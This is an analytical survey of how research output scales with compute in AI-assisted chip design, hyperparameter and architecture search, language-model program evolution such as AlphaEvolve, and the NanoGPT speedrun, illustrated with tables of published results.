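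Google has not published how much these layouts improved a whole chip, but the power saving can be roughly estimated from five blocks in the 2021 paper. AlphaChip's layouts used 13.59 watts in total and the human ones 14.12, a saving of about 4%, most of which came from one block. If an entire TPU saved 4%, a data centre with a fixed power supply could run about 4% more TPUs. That is useful at Google's scale, but it is a single gain from better placement. To keep hardware improving at a steady rate, AI would have to find new gains in every generation, and the chip industry has needed more and more research effort to do that.

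The cycle is also slow. In 2020 Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that chip designers had to guess what AI models would need two to five years later. Google taped out the Trillium layouts in October 2022 and announced the chip 19 months later, in May 2024. Factories take months to build a chip's layers, and engineers must then test the chips and install them in servers.

Chip design times seem to be falling. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, says AI is cutting the usual 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI and Broadcom took to tape-out in about nine months. The analysis gives no estimate of how long the same team would have taken without AI, so the example is weak evidence that AI sped up the design.

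Verification limits how much faster design can get. Engineers can't patch finished silicon like software, and a serious flaw can require another manufacturing run, so they test a design extensively in simulation before tape-out. Accurate scoring also takes time. If each score takes 72 hours, a team can fit only about 90 rounds into nine months, although it can test many layouts in each round.

Suppose a chip takes 21 months to design and another 12 to manufacture, test and install. Cutting the design time to nine months would shorten the cycle from 33 months to 21, making it about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI could design and verify the chip instantly, the cycle would still take 12 months, so the hardware designed by one generation of AI would not be available to the next until a year later.

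## Hyperparameter and architecture search in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers can test a design without manufacturing anything. They change a setting, retrain the model and measure its performance, often within minutes or hours. Because these trials are quick and easy to repeat, researchers have compared search methods more thoroughly in machine learning than in chemistry or chip design.

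A model learns its parameters from data during training. Hyperparameters are settings that someone must choose before training starts, such as the number of layers in a neural network and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Training fails if the learning rate is much too high and takes too long if it is much too low.

### How search methods spend a budget

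Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. With five values each, four hyperparameters take 625 training runs and six take 15,625. Random search draws a new value for every hyperparameter in every trial. Bayesian optimization, also used in robot laboratories, fits a statistical model to the earlier trials and uses it to pick the next one. One common version, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), compares the settings of the best trials with those of the rest and proposes values that are more common among the best.

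All three methods usually train every candidate to the end, even when it is clearly doing badly. Successive halving avoids much of this waste. It trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst and gives the survivors more time. Suppose a full training run takes 81 units of compute and the search keeps the best third after each round:

| Round | Candidates | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
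| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

If every round restarts training from scratch, the whole search uses 405 units. That is enough for only five full runs, but the search tests 81 candidates.

Dropping weak candidates early risks losing those that start slowly and finish well. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) proposed Hyperband, which runs several searches, some of which drop candidates early and some late. On some problems it was more than ten times as fast as competing methods.

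Hyperband still chooses its candidates at random, which limits its returns at large budgets. *BOHB* (Falkner et al., 2018) notes that Hyperband easily beats random search at small and medium budgets, but that its lead typically shrinks at large ones. In the example above, early stopping examines about 16 times as many candidates for the same compute, but further improvements still require more and more random draws. BOHB therefore keeps the early stopping but uses a Bayesian model to choose the candidates.

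### Why random search beats a grid

Grid search wastes trials when only some of the hyperparameters matter. Nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three values of each hyperparameter, while nine random trials test nine values of each. In a worked exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), only one of two hyperparameters matters, and 5% of its range gives good results. Nine trials then have about a 15% chance of finding a good value with grid search and a 37% chance with random search.

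Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, used random search to tune seven hyperparameters of small neural networks on eight image datasets. Earlier researchers had used grids averaging 100 trials on these datasets, and eight random trials did as well or better. On any one dataset, only one to four of the hyperparameters made much difference. The learning rate always mattered, but which others mattered varied, so no small grid would have suited all eight datasets.

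They also tested a larger search space, which added options for preprocessing the images. Many of these options were harmful, which made the search harder with few trials, and random search now needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more trials, however, it found better networks than it had in the smaller space.

Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older kind of neural network with up to 32 hyperparameters. Bergstra and Bengio compared 128 random trials with an expert's mix of manual and grid search, which had averaged 41 trials. Random search found a better network on one dataset, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and colleagues (2011) had already called random search unreliable for deep belief networks and found significantly better networks with methods that learn from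 earlier trials.

### How much does Bayesian optimization add?

Two large comparisons seem to disagree about how much better Bayesian optimization is than random search. Jamieson and Talwalkar's 2026 talk on their earlier work, *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, describes one of them, a test on 117 datasets with 200 to more than 400 trials each. The model-based methods TPE and SMAC ranked above random search on average, but random search running at twice the speed ranked above both, which suggests an acceleration factor (AF) below 2. This result is the basis for the advice to give random search twice the budget when using it as a baseline.

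The 2020 black-box optimization challenge, by contrast, showed a very large advantage. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner et al., 2021) reports that 61 of the 65 teams beat random search when each method had 128 trials. Random search would have needed 15,512 trials to match the winning team, an AF of 121.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of target. Random search has a 50% chance of finding a configuration in the top 0.54% with 128 trials, and in the top 0.0045% with 15,512. As in the robot laboratories, the AF rises steeply near the optimum, so an AF of 121 can correspond to a modest difference in score. Jamieson and Talwalkar compared average ranks, which also do not measure the size of the gaps in score.

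They also measured error on test data that the search had not used, whereas the challenge scored methods on the validation data that guided their search. A very thorough search may find settings that fit the validation data slightly too well, and some of the gain would disappear on new data.

The two tests also used different problems. Jamieson and Talwalkar estimate that their datasets had a real complexity of about 15 hyperparameters, and say that Bayesian optimization works best with about five or fewer. The challenge used standard machine-learning models, which tend to have few hyperparameters. Its teams also had about three months to refine their methods, and the software had improved in the years between the tests.

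The practical value depends on the cost of a trial. Even an AF of 2 would save a lot of money when each training run costs thousands of dollars.

### Rankings that change with the budget

The best method at one budget may be a poor choice at another. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) therefore recommends reporting the expected best score at every budget up to the one used. The best-of-n calculation uses the scores from many random trials to estimate the distribution of the best score in n new trials. The mean of that distribution is the expected best score after n trials, which researchers can plot against n.

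In an invented example, a simple model scores between 78% and 82%, with every value equally likely. A more complex model scores 90% in one trial out of ten and 70% in the rest.

| Trials for each model | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, expected best | 80.0% | 81.3% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| Complex model, expected best | 72.0% | 78.2% | 83.0% | 87.6% |

Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many hyperparameter settings researchers try for each. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a neural network on rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher score beyond that. If a paper reported only the final scores, readers would conclude that the neural network is better without learning that it needs more tuning.

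The curve can also reveal unfair comparisons. Dodge and colleagues used it to estimate how much tuning earlier researchers had done. In one case the baselines had received too few trials, and in another the team had used about 18 days of processor time without reporting it.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimator is biased downward. If the only recorded scores are 70 and 80, it estimates the expected best of two trials as 77.5, because it can draw the same trial twice. They derived an unbiased version. The difference matters most when n, the number of trials whose expected best is being estimated, is close to the number actually run, which is where researchers usually want to compare their final results.

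### The falling cost of architecture search

Architecture search extends the same idea from a network's settings to its structure, such as which operations it performs and how its layers connect. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google made it famous with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They used one neural network to propose designs for another and rewarded it based on the accuracy of each trained design. The search trained 12,800 designs on 800 GPUs.

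Later methods needed far less computation because they did not train every design separately. ENAS, which Hieu Pham and colleagues introduced in 2018, puts all the candidate designs inside one large network, where they share parameters. A program can then score a new design almost immediately, because the design's parameters already have reasonable values. DARTS, by Hanxiao Liu and colleagues, also shares parameters, but it adjusts the design gradually during training instead of proposing complete designs one by one.

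Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much these search rules contributed in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They kept the shared parameters and the same set of possible designs but picked designs at random. The next table shows the error of the resulting networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

| Search | Cost in GPU-days | Test error |
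|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2017 | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet, a follow-up by Zoph, Le and colleagues, 2018 | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS, 2018 | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, 2019 | 4 | 2.76% |
| Random search with shared parameters, 2019 | 2.7 | 2.85% |

The processor time needed for a search fell about 45,000-fold between the first search and ENAS, though faster processors account for part of this. The networks' accuracy changed much less. Zoph and Le's network had an error rate only 0.09 percentage points lower than the best earlier network of a similar kind. The larger drop, from 3.65% to 2.65%, came mostly from cutout, a training technique that blanks out part of each image. All the later results in the table use cutout. Without it, NASNet's error rate was 3.41%.

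NASNet was much more efficient than Zoph and Le's network, with about a tenth as many parameters. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a bigger version was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design and needed 28% less computation. Architecture search produced useful networks, but further searching soon brought little extra accuracy.

Random search came within 0.09 percentage points of DARTS, a gap about as large as the normal variation between training runs. Most of the saving in computation therefore came from sharing parameters, and most of the accuracy came from the set of possible designs, which people had chosen carefully. The search method might matter more in a set with more bad designs.

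### Tuning a small model to train a large one

None of these methods makes it affordable to tune a large language model directly. If one training run costs $50 million, even ten trials would cost half a billion dollars. Developers instead tune small models and try to transfer the settings to the large one.

In a standard network, the best learning rate usually falls as the layers get wider, because each unit adds up more inputs and the same change to every parameter has a larger total effect. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out how to adjust for this in *Tensor Programs V*. With the usual training method, their scheme halves the hidden layers' learning rate whenever the width doubles, and it also rescales the starting parameters and the output. The best settings for a narrow network are then close to the best for a wide one.

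"Tensor Programs V" (2022) reports tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using the settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, of the same size. Tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run. With the same amount of data, each run of the small model needs roughly 1/170 as much compute as a run of the large one, and shorter runs need even less.

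The method doesn't work for every hyperparameter. The best regularization strength, for example, depends on both model size and the amount of training data. The theory also covers width better than depth or training length.

According to Jamieson and Talwalkar, language-model developers also use a less formal method, in which they train several small models, enlarge the best ones, train those on more data, and repeat. This is similar to successive halving, except that the models grow between rounds. It lets developers test many ideas with little compute, but only if the ideas that do best in small models also do best in large ones.

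### Speed-ups over weak baselines

Research on optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training, shows how misleading small tests can be. Most language-model developers have used AdamW, and researchers have repeatedly claimed that new optimizers reach the same result 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tuned ten optimizers separately and compared them on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

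Many of the claimed gains came from poorly tuned baselines. Several papers had trained AdamW with a learning rate taken from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as the biggest speed-ups claimed for other optimizers. Using the same settings for every optimizer was also unfair, because the best settings for one may be poor for another.

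The best new optimizers' advantage over a well-tuned AdamW shrank as models grew, from about 1.4 times the speed at 100 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Comparing optimizers before training ends could also reverse their ranking, because those that lag in the middle may catch up when the learning rate falls near the end.

Researchers still disagree about how much the new optimizers help in very large models. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that one of them, Muon, needed about half as much compute as AdamW. The company also used a version of Muon to train a trillion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues tuned more optimizers under the same conditions, but their largest model was nearly a thousand times smaller than Moonshot's.

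When an automated research system finds a 40% speed-up in a small model, the gain may shrink to 10% in a larger one, or it may only reflect a badly chosen learning rate. Ruling out these possibilities takes further experiments, some of them at a larger and more expensive scale.

### Language models against classical tuners

In 2026 several groups compared language models with these older methods on equal budgets. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) used Karpathy's task of improving the code that trains a small language model. Each method had 24 hours of training on one GPU, split into five-minute trials, and ran three times. Some methods could change only 14 hyperparameters, while others could rewrite the code.

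The classical methods included TPE and CMA-ES, which samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts and reshapes it towards the best results. Ferreira and colleagues also built a hybrid, Centaur, in which CMA-ES generates a candidate for every trial but a language model can override it in 30% of trials. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The starting code scored about 0.991.

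| Method | What it could change | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

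Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to classical tuners. The evidence against the smaller model, Qwen, is strong. When it could change only the 14 settings, it barely improved on the starting code, because it kept trying near-copies of the same configuration. But Claude Opus 4.6 finished 0.0002 behind TPE, about a tenth of the typical variation between runs, and three runs are too few to tell which is better. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

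The budget counts only training time, so the classical tuners' advantage would be larger if it also counted the time the language models spent generating responses. Random search did badly partly because more than half of its trials ran out of memory and produced no result. Returns diminished quickly. None of the methods improved meaningfully after about 300 trials, and even the best one lowered the score by less than 2% from its starting value.

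It is not clear why the hybrid, Centaur, succeeded. In one run that Ferreira and colleagues examined, the language model chose 88 of the 275 trials and produced six of the 24 improvements, or about one improvement in 15 trials, compared with one in 10 for CMA-ES. The language model's suggestions may have helped mainly by moving CMA-ES away from poor regions, since the hybrid's results varied much less between runs. Centaur did worse than CMA-ES alone when its language model, Qwen, chose 80% of the trials.

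A benchmark with far fewer trials seems at first to favour language models strongly. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, took 30 machine-learning projects and gave each method five trials per project, each with about a tenth of the usual training. A score of 0 matches the project's starting settings, and 1 matches a published result. Their main ranking uses only the fifth trial, but they also report the best result found so far:

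| Method | Score on the fifth trial | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| Phi-4-14B, a small language model | 0.130 | 0.198 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.299 |

The main ranking uses each method's fifth trial, which for random search is just another random draw and reflects nothing the search found earlier. Anyone tuning a real model would keep the best result so far. When methods are ranked by that result, GPT-5.5's lead over random search is too small to distinguish from chance, and random search beats Phi-4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still has a clear lead over GPT-5.5. However, methods whose results vary a lot by luck have an advantage under this measure.

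TPE had little opportunity to perform well here. According to Jamieson and Talwalkar, Bayesian methods typically choose their first 10 to 20 trials almost at random to fit their model. A language model can use prior knowledge from the first trial, as the human chemists did when they outperformed the algorithm over their first five experiments.

Language models also learned from the results as they went. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of intermediate trials from Qwen3-32B, its score on the fifth trial fell from 0.148 to 0.052. In the earlier test, by contrast, shuffling the results made little difference to the agents' performance.

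Agents may do best when they can use a statistical tuner as a tool. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) built an agent, Sara, that can accept the tuner's suggestions, override them or change the limits of the search. Sara did substantially better than Centaur in their tests. It only matched the best standard Bayesian methods without prior knowledge of the problem, but when given advice about the problem in ordinary language, it beat Ax, a widely used Bayesian tuner. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from using knowledge that a standard tuner can't take as input, and less from choosing experiments better.

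## Language-model systems that generate and test many candidates

In the tuning experiments, language models changed settings or edited one training script over a few hundred trials. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and its successors apply the same idea to any program that a computer can score, and often test thousands of versions. Their developers have reported new mathematical results, faster software and improvements to chips, but have published much less about how the results depend on the amount of searching.

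### How evolutionary program search works

A common test problem is to fit 26 circles of any size into a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A researcher supplies a simple starting program that outputs a list of circles, and a second program that checks whether they fit and adds up the radii. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the automated loop that follows. The system takes one program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them and their scores into a prompt. A language model suggests edits, and the system runs the edited program, scores it and stores it in the database for later rounds.

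*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, because the model mostly edits programs that have scored well. Weaker programs are sometimes chosen too, since one may lead to a better solution later. Under one possible rule, the chance of selection is inversely proportional to rank, so in a database of ten programs the best is chosen 34% of the time and the worst 3%. Many systems also keep several separate populations so that an early success doesn't dominate the search.

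For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve's candidates were themselves search programs, and each was given a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. The number of candidates can therefore greatly understate the amount of searching.

### AlphaEvolve's results and its compute

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Many of the improvements were tiny. For example, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924 in a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955 about how evenly two sets of numbers can overlap.

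AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, which followed from Volker Strassen's 1969 method, needed 49. When both methods are applied recursively to blocks of 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new one needs about 10% fewer multiplications. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method. Theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37 for very large matrices, so AlphaEvolve set a record for 4 × 4 matrices but did not improve the best known exponent.

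The engineering results are easier to value. AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up of a kernel shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speed-up of it could have saved. Optimizing the kernel took days instead of the usual months of engineering. In a separate test, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, by 32%. The scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing is a formula only a few lines long. The first circuit change only removed some unnecessary bits, and the software that Google uses later in the design process had independently found the same saving.

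Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that the company regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. It also credits the system with cutting by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and with finding, in two days, better rules for managing cached data. Google DeepMind doesn't say how many candidates these results required or how many attempts failed, so the results provide little evidence about returns.

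Novikov and colleagues came closest to measuring returns in their ablations, which removed one part of the system at a time. They used matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which involves finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In one version, the system always gave the model the original program instead of earlier successes. In others, it gave the model no background information, let it edit only one function, or used a single small language model. Each of these changes made the results significantly worse.

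The ablation graphs plot performance against the percentage of the compute budget used, but do not give the size of the budget. Readers can therefore compare the versions, but cannot work out how much another thousand candidates or dollars would improve performance. Novikov and colleagues say only that thousands of samples are enough, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used millions. They also consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours, although AlphaEvolve can avoid much of this by giving candidates easy tests first and dropping those that fail.

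### How many candidates do the successors need?

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, tried to reduce the number of candidates a search needs. Their system rejects programs too similar to ones it already has and learns which of several language models is producing the largest improvements. It used 150 candidates to find a better circle packing than AlphaEvolve's.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training the language model on the problem it is being used to solve. In each round, the model writes 512 candidates, the system scores them, and training makes the best ones more likely. Fifty rounds produce 25,600 candidates, with model costs of about $500. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes a variant, UG-TTT, that trains several versions of the model side by side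 to keep the candidates varied.

| System | Candidates | Best sum of radii for 26 circles |
|---|---|---|
| Best result before AlphaEvolve | – | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Not published | 2.635863 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 150 | 2.635982 |
| UG-TTT | At most 256 to reach this result | 2.635983 |
| TTT-Discover | Budget of 25,600 | 2.635983 |

The efficiency gain in the table looks very large, but the comparison is unfair in several ways. TTT-Discover's 25,600 is the budget its developers set in advance, and the system may have found its solution much earlier. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), ShinkaEvolve's overlap checker also allowed errors of up to one ten-millionth, while AlphaEvolve's allowed none. This difference could affect the last digit in the table, but it is far too small to explain ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve.

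The instructions given to the model matter more. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt states the best known result and suggests useful optimization methods and arrangements of circles. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with most of the advice removed. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the advice but in only one without it. Three runs per prompt is a very small sample, but some of the system's apparent efficiency probably came from the people who wrote the prompt.

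Circle packing has also become too easy to distinguish between the best systems, which all reach nearly the same value. Erdős's problem is harder. With 384 candidates from a small model, UG-TTT reached a bound of only about 0.3822, well short of the best human result. TTT-Discover reached 0.380932 with 25,600 candidates from the same model, and 0.380876 with a larger one. This last result improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the human one, but it still lowered the bound by only about 0.01%.

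### Does the search method matter?

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied on two, while the second beat it on four and tied on two. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem, so these counts are rough.

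More elaborate systems can still do better. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. On the 11-dimensional kissing number problem, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while none of the three $20 searches exceeded 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so it's unclear how much of that gap its search method explains.

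The method made a very large difference when Yuksekgonul and colleagues searched for a fast kernel for an operation used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program. They tested the effects of building on earlier solutions and of training the model, with 25,600 candidates in each run:

| Builds on earlier solutions | Trains the model | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
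| No | Yes | 5,274 |
| Yes | No | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds. Training helped very little on its own, but it cut the time by 42% when the search could also build on earlier solutions. Each row is a single run, though luck is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. On another kernel task, the full method did not significantly beat the best human entry.

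Simple sampling probably works better on the mathematical problems than on kernels because a single candidate program can run a long search of its own. In TTT-Discover, each mathematical program could run for up to ten minutes, so 25,600 programs could use more than 4,000 hours of processor time in addition to the language model's. Sampling that many programs independently, with no training or reuse, was enough to beat AlphaEvolve's bound on Erdős's problem. A fast kernel combines many changes that a model is unlikely to get right in one attempt.

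Reformulating a problem can improve a result more than searching within the original formulation. On a problem about a function and its Fourier transform, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three of the $20 searches matched it. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, and all three searches reached 0.3482. The improvement from this human-designed reformulation was about 20 times as large as the improvement from the original search.

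Testing more candidates can also do harm when the score is noisy. ShinkaEvolve tested 75 generations of scaffolds, programs that make several calls to a language model and combine its answers, on 30 competition mathematics questions with three attempts at each. If 75 scaffolds were equally good and each answer independently had a 50% chance of being correct, the highest-scoring scaffold would typically score about 13 percentage points above its true accuracy. Gideoni and colleagues found that the scaffolds chosen by automated search all did worse on new questions than a majority vote among repeated answers.

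### Do discoveries rise in proportion to spending?

Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo moment for model architecture discovery*, describe ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose neural-network designs, write the code and test small versions. It ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers counted 106 designs as state of the art. They compared the designs with human-made ones on automatic benchmarks, but the score that guided the search also depended partly on a language model's opinion. The number of successful designs rose linearly with compute. Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, contrasts this result with slower growth in simpler systems.

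The linear law does not show that the best design improved in proportion to compute, because successes would also accumulate linearly if the system never learned anything. If 6% of all designs pass a fixed standard, 1,773 trials will produce about 106 successes. New records, meaning designs that beat all earlier ones, become rarer as a random search goes on. If the designs were independent random draws, the second half of the search would produce about 53 successes but on average only 0.7 records.

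Edison Scientific's *Kosmos* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an AI system that analyses data and reads scientific papers in repeated cycles. Scientists working with the company counted the findings they considered valuable, and the number rose linearly over runs of up to 20 cycles. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in the system's reports to be accurate. The findings come from different fields and have no common measure of quality, so the count can't show whether the quality of the best finding also rose steadily.

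A straight line can also fit data with sharply diminishing returns. If the number of discoveries grew as the square root of spending, a straight line fitted to the whole curve would explain 96% of the variation, even though an additional unit of spending at the end would yield less than a third as many discoveries as one after the first tenth of the spending.

NOVA, the model by Avestimehr and colleagues introduced earlier, predicts this kind of slowdown. Because the total cost of D distinct discoveries grows as D^α, the cost of the next one grows as D^(α−1). In this example, the first ten discoveries cost $1,000:

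| Distinct discoveries | Total cost, α = 1.2 | Cost of the next, α = 1.2 | Total cost, α = 2 | Cost of the next, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | $120 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 20 | $2,300 | $138 | $4,000 | $400 |
| 40 | $5,280 | $158 | $16,000 | $800 |
| 80 | $12,100 | $182 | $64,000 | $1,600 |

When the number of discoveries grows eightfold, the resources needed for the next one rise by only about half if α = 1.2, but eightfold if α = 2. An experimenter could easily mistake the first case for a linear relationship.

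These figures depend on three assumptions: the chance of generating the j-th easiest discovery falls as j^(−α), there are far more possible discoveries than the system has found, and a roughly constant share of candidates is valid and passes the checker. If valid candidates become rarer, the number of candidates needed per discovery rises even faster. That number could rise more slowly, or even fall, if a better model makes hard discoveries much more likely or if each discovery makes several new ones possible.

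Retraining the model on its own discoveries may not avoid the slowdown. Avestimehr and colleagues show that it can narrow the search, because each round makes early discoveries more likely and others less likely. If each round doubles the odds of an early discovery relative to an unfound one, the ratio grows about a thousandfold in ten rounds, and the system may never find the second. Pulling the model back towards a fixed starting point prevents this, and TTT-Discover's training includes a penalty of that kind. But the total cost in NOVA still grows as D^α.

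Rovai's model allows earlier discoveries to help with later ones. If N is the number of discoveries so far, it grows at the rate

dN/dt = K × N^k × e^(−μN).

Here K sets the overall speed, k measures how much existing discoveries help generate new candidates, and μ is the share of candidates that each discovery makes redundant. With μ = 0.001, 37% of candidates are still new after 1,000 discoveries, but only 5% after 3,000.

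Rovai tested whether earlier discoveries help with later ones by running a program that looks for equations in arithmetic, logic and operations on lists. The program counted an equation when both sides gave the same answer on test inputs. In some runs, the equation also had to not follow from earlier ones. If earlier discoveries help, the count should at first grow faster than linearly, but it did so in only 11 of 592 short runs.

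Five longer runs, of 500 steps each, also left it unclear how growth slows. A curve that levels off fitted the complete runs best. But when Rovai fitted the curves to the first 100 steps and used them to forecast the next 400, a power law, which has no ceiling, was more accurate in all five runs. The runs ended with about 900 to 1,200 rules, roughly where the model predicts levelling off will begin.

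The curve that forecast growth better differed between two libraries of computer-checked mathematics. For Mathlib, which grew by fewer than 10,000 files in five years, Rovai used the first 30 months to forecast the next 30. The levelling-off curve was typically off by about 3,300 files, compared with 23,900 for the power law. For an older library, Mathematical Components, the power law forecast the number of updates far better. File and update counts are crude measures of discovery, and the growth of both libraries also depends on how many people contribute.

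## People and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

Most reports on program search don't compare its results with what people would have achieved with the same money. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, allows that comparison. Contestants have published every record-setting program since May 2024, and in 2026 several groups set AI agents to work on the same problem.

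### Seventy-seven records

The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and trains on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. Contestants can change the model's structure, the optimizer, the training schedule and the low-level code. Each record starts from the previous record's program, so the gains accumulate.

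Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell 20% in three months.

In an April 2026 analysis, METR used Claude to help sort the records by the origin and depth of their ideas:

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
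|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a library for computing attention | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | Skip connections, borrowed from image processing | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the contest | The Muon optimizer | 1.6 times |

These factors multiply to roughly the full 31. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records used invented ideas. Contestants seem to have used up most of the ideas they could borrow and then had to find their own.

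METR rated an idea as shallow if it only involved a step like changing a setting or installing a library, and as deep if it was novel or came from an unexpected field. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a 21-fold speed-up, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ones. But these ratings cover only what the contestant did and leave out the research behind it. One record gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated library other people had written. Deep ideas also kept appearing, including a new form of attention in January 2026 that cut the time by 3.1%.

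Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 list an AI agent as a co-contributor. METR rated the ideas in all four as shallow or moderate. One agent replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%. Another noticed that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months. Recent human records are similar, so these four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The teams didn't disclose how much computing they used or how many attempts failed.

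### What a 1% speed-up costs in human labour

Nobody logged the hours that went into the contest, so METR estimated them. For a study published in July 2026, it interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. They recalled 142 hours of work for a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. They spent most of that time on failed attempts. One contestant spent three days trying about 30 ideas before one worked.

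METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code changes and related discussion. METR warned it in the prompt that a five-line change can take weeks to find, but its total for the six records was still 37% below the contestants' own total. METR therefore multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58, which gave about 1,650 hours for the whole contest up to April 2026, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

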